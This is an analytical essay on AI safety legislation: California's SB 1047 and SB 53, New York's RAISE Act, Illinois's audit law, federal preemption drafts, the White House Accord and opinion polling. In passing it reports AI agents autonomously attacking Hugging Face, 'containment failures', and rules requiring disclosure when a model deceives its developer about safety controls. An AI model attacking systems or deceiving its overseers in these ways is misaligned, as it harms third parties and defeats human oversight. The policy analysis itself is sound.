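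Wiener's answer differs from the committee's June analysis, which twice quoted a warning from OpenAI employees about "human extinction". The analysis also quoted the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause as evidence that the danger needed attention, so a maximal demand had become part of the official case for a moderate bill. But by August Wiener, the bill's author, was playing down the fear behind that demand, which is close to what Nate Soares complained about.

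### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a risky setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

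Newsom rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe, and he thought the state might well need its own law if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI was developing. He also noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen other bills on specific, known risks from AI.

Supporters did not believe the explanation. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources from the campaign for the bill, argued that hardly anyone opposed SB 1047 for being too lenient on small models. It suggested that Newsom had listened to wealthy allies, including the investor Ron Conway, who had donated $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and had apparently lobbied against the bill. The blog offers no direct evidence that these allies changed Newsom's mind, and its sources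 may have been biased because they had just lost.

Newsom's later decision is better evidence. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a fixed computing threshold, whether or not they are used in risky settings, and puts its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue. If his objections to these features had been decisive in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 too, unless he had changed his mind since. The two bills differ much more in what they require. SB 1047 would have made companies take reasonable care and hold back dangerous models, while SB 53 lets them set their own standards and, according to Wiener's office, creates no new liability for harm that AI causes.

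The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill's 29 votes in the Senate were enough, but its 49 votes in the Assembly were five short.

### The working group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to help California develop workable rules. The bill's supporters had reason to be suspicious of the group. Li had written an article against the bill that opponents in Congress had cited. According to Astral Codex Ten, she had also founded a billion-dollar AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that fought the bill.

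The group was more favourable to regulation than they had feared. Its final report, published on June 17, 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing any bill. According to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group wrote that evidence of biological and other weapons risks, and of possible loss of control, had grown even since its draft in March. The group also saw a need for companies to publish information about their systems.

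Wiener had begun SB 53 earlier that year as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. After the report, he added requirements for safety plans and incident reports. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* cites his office as saying that the report heavily influenced these amendments. The governor's own experts had recommended the bill's main idea, which made it awkward for him to veto the bill.

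SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold, safety plans, whistleblower protection and plans for the public cluster. It left out the duty of care, the shutdown requirement, the limit on release and the audits. Wiener weakened the bill further in late bargaining with industry. But he gained one requirement that SB 1047 had not spelled out, that developers tell the state if they catch a model deceiving them about its safety controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

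OpenAI again argued for national rules instead, in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*. Anthropic supported the bill, this time without needing a public round of concessions first.

### How the RAISE Act changed after it passed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53. The version passed then was closer to SB 1047, with the limit on release that its sponsor, Alex Bores, defended and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken or reject it. In November, Leading the Future, a political committee funded partly by Andreessen Horowitz, said it would spend against Bores's campaign for Congress.

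Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language based on SB 53. The changes removed the limit on release, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and defined large developers by revenue instead of spending on computing. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. But the final act does not protect whistleblowers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

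New York's legislators had asked for much more than California's new law required, but the law they got requires only a little more than California's. This fits the bargaining model, in which making a bill stricter than the governor will accept gains nothing. It also suggests that an enacted law can be a stronger reference point than an opening demand. Governor Hochul could use a text that another large state had already adopted and that the leading companies could accept.

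### How Illinois got its audits

Illinois legislators had several AI bills to choose from in 2026. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* proposed safety plans for both frontier developers and chatbot companies, with outside audits of the large developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* shared its title with the eventual law, but its official summary lists no audits. A third bill, SB 3444, was the liability bill that OpenAI supported. Legislators then amended SB 315, replacing its entire text with a version that included yearly audits.

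The bill met little resistance. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. TechNet, a trade group, objected to the audits in May, arguing that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to follow.

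Several features made the audits easier for companies to accept. The audits do not start until 2028, and they check only compliance, not whether a model is safe. Companies can also impose strict security on auditors, such as requiring them to read documents on site and restricting their note-taking. The big developers already had to publish safety plans in California and would soon have to in New York, so most of SB 315 would require little extra from them.

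The law still requires the auditor to be independent. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must describe any serious departure from the rules and assess whether the company's safety staff have enough authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A company may comply by following a federal incident-reporting standard instead, but only if that standard also requires comparable audits.

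OpenAI's support was a change from its position on SB 1047. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel". Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism". Illinois's advocates deserve some credit for timing, because they asked for one addition to a text that the companies had already accepted.

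Events probably helped too. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, cited an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly. The legislature acted before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain the vote.

The Illinois audits are weaker than those California rejected. Starting in 2026, auditors under SB 1047 would have assessed whether a company met all its duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois law, called it "a huge step forward" but wanted the next step to be having outsiders judge whether models were ready for release.

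### Whether SB 1047 made SB 53 possible

Some supporters of SB 1047 think the campaign partly succeeded even though the bill failed. The sponsors' statement on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), said the bill had brought AI safety to the "forefront of a national movement for action". Newsom partly agreed, writing that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. But the sponsors had just lost and Newsom had just disappointed them, so both had reason to say the effort was worthwhile.

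Some opponents had also offered to accept a milder law. In the CCIA letter *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), business groups asked Newsom for a veto but said they would even support "doing something similar" through an executive order or a bill the following year. MacKenzie notes in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that members of Congress who asked for the veto also said they supported some of the bill's provisions. It is easy to promise support for an unwritten bill while trying to defeat a real one, but Wiener could quote these promises when he tried again.

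SB 1047 could have helped SB 53 in three ways. It may have made the later bill look mild by comparison. It may have pushed Newsom into a public commitment, since he said California must act when he vetoed it and then appointed experts to advise him. It also supplied tested language that SB 53 could reuse. There is good evidence for the commitment and the language, but very little for the comparison, because no legislator or official is known to have said that SB 53 seemed acceptable only after SB 1047.

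That difference matters when deciding how much to ask for, because only the comparison requires asking for more than one expects to get. An advocate can write good legislative language or get a promise from a governor with a moderate bill. Models also improved a great deal between the two bills, and the working group cited new evidence of danger. These developments might have persuaded Newsom to sign a disclosure law even if Wiener had never written SB 1047.

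### What the veto cost

Teri Olle directs Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors. In the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), she said the veto forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" to put responsible rules around AI development. If advocates could have won a disclosure law in 2024, choosing a stronger bill delayed California's published safety plans and incident reports by a year.

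Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, thought something smaller could pass. After the veto, he suggested splitting SB 1047 into pieces on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and bet that serious work on any one of them would produce "something sensible" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). States later did roughly what he suggested, with California passing transparency and whistleblower rules and Illinois adding audits. Newsom signed many narrower AI bills in September 2024, which suggests that he might have signed a disclosure law that year too.

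Nobody tried a disclosure bill in 2024, and companies might have fought it almost as hard as they fought SB 1047. OpenAI's objection to state laws applied to weak and strong ones alike, and it still did not support SB 53 a year later. The working group's report also gave SB 53 a kind of official approval that a 2024 bill would have lacked.

Because of the veto, California also went without the parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. SB 1047 counted a model acting by itself, or a critical failure of the controls on it, as a safety incident if this clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. That definition would probably have covered the 2026 Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not cover. Illinois's law has a similar gap, because it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model also deceived its developer in a dangerous way. SB 1047 would also have required security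 from the start of training. On August 21, 2026, exactly two years after writing to oppose that bill, OpenAI asked California for stronger security throughout development.

There is less evidence that the fight permanently hardened opponents. It clearly organised them in 2024, and investors were still spending against Bores in 2025. But not all the companies that opposed SB 1047 stayed hostile, as OpenAI showed in Illinois. Some supporters had warned that if the industry killed a light bill, people who disliked technology would write a much harsher one. Instead, Wiener wrote the next bill too, and it was milder than SB 1047.

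### How much was at stake in the four bills

Wiener called SB 1047 "a light touch, commonsense measure" when it went to Newsom, and an Assembly analysis later described SB 53 in almost the same words. Calvin also called SB 1047 light-touch. The bill would have required disclosure, incident reporting, testing and audits, and banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. It would not have paused training unless something had already gone wrong. These campaigns therefore allow a comparison between a stronger moderate bill and weaker ones, but provide little evidence about what happens when advocates demand a halt.

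The reaction to SB 1047 shows that a moderate bill can still get a reputation as extreme. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) called it "heavy-handed", and other critics treated its sponsors as doomsayers. Asking for little may protect moderate advocates less than they hope. But a bill for a real pause might have met much stronger opposition, and no such bill came close to passing in these states.

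Four bills are also too few to separate the possible causes, especially since they are not independent. Hochul's negotiators borrowed from SB 53, and Illinois borrowed from both earlier laws. The same companies lobbied in all three states, some advocates worked on more than one bill, and all three governors were Democrats. AI became more capable each year, so a later bill might have done better regardless of what came before it. Much of the testimony comes from people who had won or lost and wanted to explain why.

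A more informative case would compare a state where one legislator proposes a pause and another proposes an audit law in the same session with a similar state where only the audit law is proposed. In Illinois, by contrast, the bill that drew attention alongside SB 315 was SB 3444, which critics attacked for requiring too little of companies. If comparison with another bill helped win mandatory audits there, that other bill was weaker than SB 315.

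## Whether first rules lead to stronger ones or become a ceiling

Illinois added audits to a text that California had already adopted. Supporters of moderate demands hope this will keep happening and that each rule will make the next one easier to pass. Many critics expect an early, mild rule to use up the political will to regulate and become the strictest rule anyone can get. A reporting law that does little by itself would be much more valuable if it made a far stronger law likely, but it could do more harm than good if it blocked one.

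### Policy feedback

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the effect of an existing policy on later politics. Paul Pierson's article *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes two main ways it works. A policy gives some people money, jobs or a reason to invest, so they have something to defend. It also gives people information, which can change what they think the problem is and who should solve it.

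A first AI law could lead to stronger ones. Officials who read incident reports learn where the law has gaps. Once a company has hired people to write safety plans and deal with regulators, an extra duty costs it less than the first one did. Audit firms that earn money from yearly checks will want more of them. A legislator drafting a second law can also reuse definitions that companies already know how to apply.

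But legislators who have passed an AI safety law can tell voters they have dealt with the problem and move on to other issues. Companies that have built their procedures around a mild rule have reason to defend it against a strict one. They may also want the same rule nationwide, and Congress can use an existing state law as a model for a federal one. The federal law can then preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. States can still pass stricter rules if the federal law sets only a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling.

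A compliance department may push both toward stronger rules and toward a ceiling, because it makes a new audit cheaper for its company but also gives the company a reason to prefer one national rule to a different rule in each state. Pierson's theory is better at explaining why policies last than whether they get stricter, and a weak policy can last for decades. Other policies shrink. Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver, in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), describe policies that impose such visible losses that they strengthen their own opponents.

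### The room that a first law leaves

The invented bargaining example from the section on opening positions shows why a mild law could make a strict one harder to pass. The strictness of an AI law runs from 0 to 100, and a governor signs a bill only if it is closer to the governor's ideal than current law is. Suppose AI becomes more alarming and the governor's ideal rises. Leaving the legislature aside, the table compares what the governor would then sign if the state had no AI law and if it already had one at 30.

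| Governor's new ideal | Strictest bill signed with no law in force | Strictest bill signed with a law at 30 in force |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | Nothing above 30 |
| 35 | 70 | 40 |
| 50 | 100 | 70 |

With no law in force, a governor whose ideal is 35 would accept a law as strong as 70. Once there is a law at 30, the governor is nearly satisfied and would accept nothing stronger than 40. The first law has made the existing situation more tolerable, so advocates have less to bargain with.

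The comparison assumes that the governor's ideal would have risen anyway. If it rose from 15 to 35 only because of what officials learned from the first law, the choice is between 40 with that law and 30 without it. A stricter law can follow only if the first law or something else changes what people want, whereas the first law can become a ceiling just by existing. The table also leaves out the protection that a law at 30 gives in the meantime, which matters a great deal if a catastrophe might happen before the next bill.

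### Ozone and cigarettes

Rules to protect the ozone layer became much stricter within a few years. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to little more than research and the exchange of information. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to phase these chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date forward to 1996.

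The protocol's design made this easier, because its members had to review the science regularly and could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty. Some large chemical companies also expected to profit from selling substitutes. But not all the credit belongs to the information-sharing agreement, because British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after it was signed.

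By contrast, the first American law on cigarette warnings acted as a ceiling. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission decided to require a warning, on packets and in advertisements, that smoking could cause death. The next year Congress passed a milder rule, which required packets to carry a caution that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" and barred states from requiring a different health statement on them. Congress also blocked compulsory warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. In 1970 it banned cigarette commercials on radio and television but indefinitely barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. States regained part of that power only in 2009.

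In both cases the first rule was mainly about information, and evidence of the danger grew. The ozone negotiators kept the power to tighten their rules, while Congress took power from the state and federal officials most likely to go further. The AI Now Institute has warned about a federal disclosure law that blocks state regulation, which would closely resemble the cigarette law.

### The spread of state laws

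Three states passed safety laws for frontier developers within ten months. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes New York's law as building on California's SB 53. Illinois then went further than either. The precedent helped, since later states could copy language that companies had already accepted.

The precedent also held New York back, since SB 53 gave Governor Hochul milder language to replace a stricter bill. California's law was close to a ceiling for New York, but the state after that used it as a starting point. The difference probably depended less on the law than on what each governor was willing to sign.

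Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois kept pushing for AI safety measures after writing the three laws. In September 2026 they asked the leading AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Senators Andrew Gounardes of New York and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois also signed the request. The companies would jointly negotiate how fast to develop more powerful models, and independent third parties would check that they kept to the agreement. The slowdown would last until safety research caught up.

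This is a good example of feedback. Passing the laws had made these five legislators known as authorities on frontier AI and given them allies in other states. They used that position to ask for something much stronger, contrary to the fear that a reporting law would satisfy the legislators who wrote it.

But the legislators said they acted when they did because of the release of Astra and new details of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Reports filed under the state laws do not seem to have prompted the letter, so the letter is weak evidence that disclosure rules create pressure for further rules. The legislators also asked companies for a voluntary agreement and did not announce pacing bills. If none of the three states follows with a binding rule on pacing, the letter will look more like a sign of the limits of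 state law.

### The 99 to 1 vote

The first serious attempt at a federal ceiling on state AI laws included no federal rule to replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the idea by tying it to broadband money and then by negotiating a five-year version with exceptions, such as for child safety. That compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

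Many senators were abandoning a deal that had already failed, so the vote doesn't show near-unanimous support for state regulation. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass a moratorium, voted to remove it. The vote also came before California, New York or Illinois had enacted a frontier safety law, so those laws cannot have caused the attempt to pass a moratorium. The administration kept trying to block state AI laws by other means, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

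The result did show that a measure overriding state rules was very hard to pass if it put no federal rules in their place. Later proposals all offered federal safety rules in return for overriding the states.

### The federal drafts of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the first of these, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that for three years it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

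The draft borrowed heavily from state laws, including the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and, with small changes, its definition of a catastrophe. But its penalties were much heavier. A company could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

Under the draft, states would have kept their standards, with a stronger penalty, but lost the ability to improve them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft takes the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling". For example, if Congress had passed a three-year ceiling based on SB 53 as soon as California enacted that law, Illinois could not have required audits in 2026.

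Obernolte and Trahan revised the safety part of the draft and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. According to a press release republished by Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the override of state law after seven weeks of comments, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge switched from opposing the bill to endorsing it. In another release on the site, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date".

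Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less satisfied. It objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The sponsors disagreed about the bill's purpose. Trahan described "a single, clear national standard", while Representative Suhas Subramanyam called it "only the first step", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House sent the bill to committee the day the sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending there.

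By September, Senate negotiators were considering a larger exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report based on interviews with people close to the talks. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, although companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. In return, the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators were the Republican majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

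| Proposal | Main federal safety rule | Effect on state AI laws | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Blocks most of them for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Published safety plans and audits | Overrides those on model development for three years | Sponsors reworked the safety part into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Published safety plans, audits and incident reports | Overrides fewer than the June draft | Pending in a House committee |
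| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care and power to block releases | Overrides them | No text published by mid-September |

Federal offers became stronger between the 2025 moratorium and the Senate draft. The moratorium would have given states nothing in return for giving up their powers. The Senate draft contains a version of the duty of care that Newsom vetoed in SB 1047, as well as a power to block models, which no state law includes. The spread of state laws may have helped cause this change. A company that faces different rules in each state has more reason to accept even a fairly strict federal law if it replaces the state laws. If so, companies accept stronger rules in exchange for preemption, and advocates who refuse any preemption may lose the stronger rules too.

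Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who opposed preemption in the June draft, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". On frontier safety, the House proposals come close to meeting that test when compared only with current state laws, but they look worse if one expects states to keep passing stronger ones. The Senate proposal could easily meet the test, but only if negotiators keep the power to block models in the bill.

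### The retreats in Colorado and Europe

Legislators can also weaken a rule before it takes effect. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and relies mainly on notices and explanations for the people affected.

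The European Union has delayed its AI Act but kept most of it. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply from August 2026. In May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to delay most of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. They made few changes to the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

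Neither retreat is good evidence about frontier safety laws. Colorado's law dealt with discrimination and covered a very large number of businesses, many of which had never hired anyone to manage AI risk. The American frontier laws put their main duties on a few rich companies. In Europe, the rules most similar to the American ones largely survived.

But both retreats came before the rules applied. Until a law takes effect, companies can see what it will cost, but nobody has received its protection and no officials or auditors depend on it, so the support that makes a policy last has not had time to develop. By this reasoning, California's disclosure rules are safer than Illinois's audits, which do not begin until 2028. Opponents have more than a year to delay or override the audits before anyone can point to a problem an auditor found.

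### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
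- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent board members oversees all of this.

The outside assessment is broader on paper than the compliance audits in Illinois, but the Accord created no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

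The administration has since put some pressure on the companies. Its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The Accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore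 meet every deadline before anyone outside it had assessed any of its models.

The signatories and the president's allies already disagree about whether the Accord replaces law. It states that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei called it only "a start" and outlined a federal law two months later. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as largely settling the matter. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

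An earlier set of promises, by contrast, was meant to precede regulation. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, which said it would also seek bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as steps to take while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". Biden issued an executive order, but Trump revoked it, and Congress passed no general AI safety law.

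Even so, the promises did prepare the way for a law in California. Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to make companies' voluntary commitments binding, and a company can't easily call a duty impossible after promising to do the same thing. Federal officials had wanted a federal law and didn't get one, but a state legislator who had no part in the promises used them. The White House's intentions in 2026 may therefore matter less than whether any legislature uses the Accord's text.

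A state could go further in 2027 by requiring an auditor to assess whether a company's controls work, since the largest developers should already have hired one by then. If they missed the December deadline, a legislator could argue that promises were not enough. If they met it, opponents of regulation could say a law was unnecessary, and supporters could answer that it would cost the companies very little.

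### What the new Congress could do

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed by then, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave differing state laws in place, but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. In September, Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). On November 19, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Beyer released an outline for a broad, bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

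President Trump can still veto a bill, and Democrats alone will not have the votes to override him. But he dislikes the state laws, which remain in force if Congress does nothing. As in Romer and Rosenthal's school budget example, an unattractive fallback may make him accept more than he otherwise would. If so, each new state law gives Democrats a little more to bargain with, unless his administration defeats those laws in court.

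The clearest evidence that first rules lead to stronger ones would be a federal law that required safety plans and audits and let states go further. A law that overrode state rules could also count if its own rules were stricter than those in Illinois and a federal agency could tighten them without going back to Congress. The agency would also need money and staff, because if it cannot read the reports it receives, it is unlikely to learn enough to ask for better rules.

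The critics would have a strong case if Congress made SB 53's disclosure rules the national maximum and gave no agency the power to update them. They would also have a good case if Congress passed nothing and its leaders cited the Accord as the reason. A simple failure to agree would be harder to interpret, since Congress often fails to pass bills that many members want.

The Senate draft would be the hardest outcome to classify, because it would put a ceiling on state laws while imposing a stronger rule than any state has passed. Its classification would depend largely on how often the government used its power to block models. If regulators blocked or delayed a dangerous model within the first few years, the early state laws would have helped produce something close to a compulsory conditional pause. But if serious incidents continued and regulators never used the power, states would have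 given up their own authority for very little.

The length of any override matters too. If a three-year ceiling took effect in mid-2027, states could not pass stronger rules on model development until mid-2030, a long time at the present pace of AI. Congress would then have to let the ceiling expire, renew it or make it permanent, and companies that had adjusted to one national rule would lobby to keep it, as cigarette makers did when their temporary protection ran out in 1969. Legislators could make renewal harder by requiring a public report beforehand on incidents, audit results and the rules that states had wanted to pass.

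## Whether the public wants more than policymakers assume

How far Congress goes in 2027 will depend partly on what its members think voters want. Advocates often tell politicians that the public is ahead of them on AI, meaning that most people support strong measures and that policymakers underestimate how many do. Pollsters have tested the first claim repeatedly since 2025, but hardly anyone has tested the second.

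### What pollsters asked

When the Future of Life Institute published its 2025 statement against superintelligence, it also released the poll most closely tied to a maximal demand. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, describes the method and results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute sponsored the poll, and its own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), leads with the findings that 64 percent of adults think superhuman AI should be delayed until it is proven safe and controllable, or never developed, and that 5 percent support the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

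Three pollsters with no stake in AI policy have asked about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February. The other two polls followed the containment failures of summer 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes one by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Words in quotation marks in the table are the pollsters' own.

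| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Sept. 29–Oct. 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should companies develop superhuman AI, if at all? | 30% never; 34% only once they confirm it can be controlled and made safe; 5% "as quickly as possible" |
| Future of Life Institute | Same poll | Same sample | Support or oppose an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
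| Pew Research Center | Feb. 17–23, 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% "too quickly"; 19% "at about the right pace"; 2% "too slowly"; 16% "not sure" |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | 66% standards; 21% ban |
| AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | 64% too fast; 8% too slow |
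| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released Sept. 30, 2026 | US adults | Which of four options is closest to what AI companies should do? | 30% "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated"; 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Same sample | Make companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support; 9% oppose |

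The samples differ in quality. AP-NORC selects its panel at random, while the AI Policy Institute used online panels that people volunteer to join. Volunteers may differ from other voters in ways that weighting by age, education and past vote does not correct.

### Worry, regulation, slowing and banning

Someone who worries about AI may not want a law, and someone who wants a law may not want a ban. Of the three, worry is the easiest to establish. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The size of the negative group depends on which answers a survey offers. Pew offered a middle answer, roughly that people were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent chose it, while 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited.

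Fear of extinction varies far more with the wording of the question. Quinnipiac found 73 percent of adults concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In March 2026, YouGov found 41 percent concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). These results are compatible, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen and still think it unlikely. Advocates would therefore be misreading the Quinnipiac result if they said that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to kill everyone. In the same poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

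Regulation has the broadest support. Besides the 86 percent for independent standards, Quinnipiac found that 91 percent think it important for the country to establish guardrails. People agree much less about who should write the rules. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. A month later, 63 percent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. AP-NORC found that 39 percent trust neither party to handle AI well. A voter can want rules and still distrust any bill a legislator is likely to propose.

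Poll results on the pace of AI are unusually stable. About 60 percent of voters told Fox News in January that AI use was moving too quickly, and Pew and AP-NORC later recorded 63 and 64 percent. YouGov (2026) recorded 71 percent in early May. Pew's figure was close to AP-NORC's even though Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. However, people who think AI is moving too quickly may want anything from slower product launches to a treaty.

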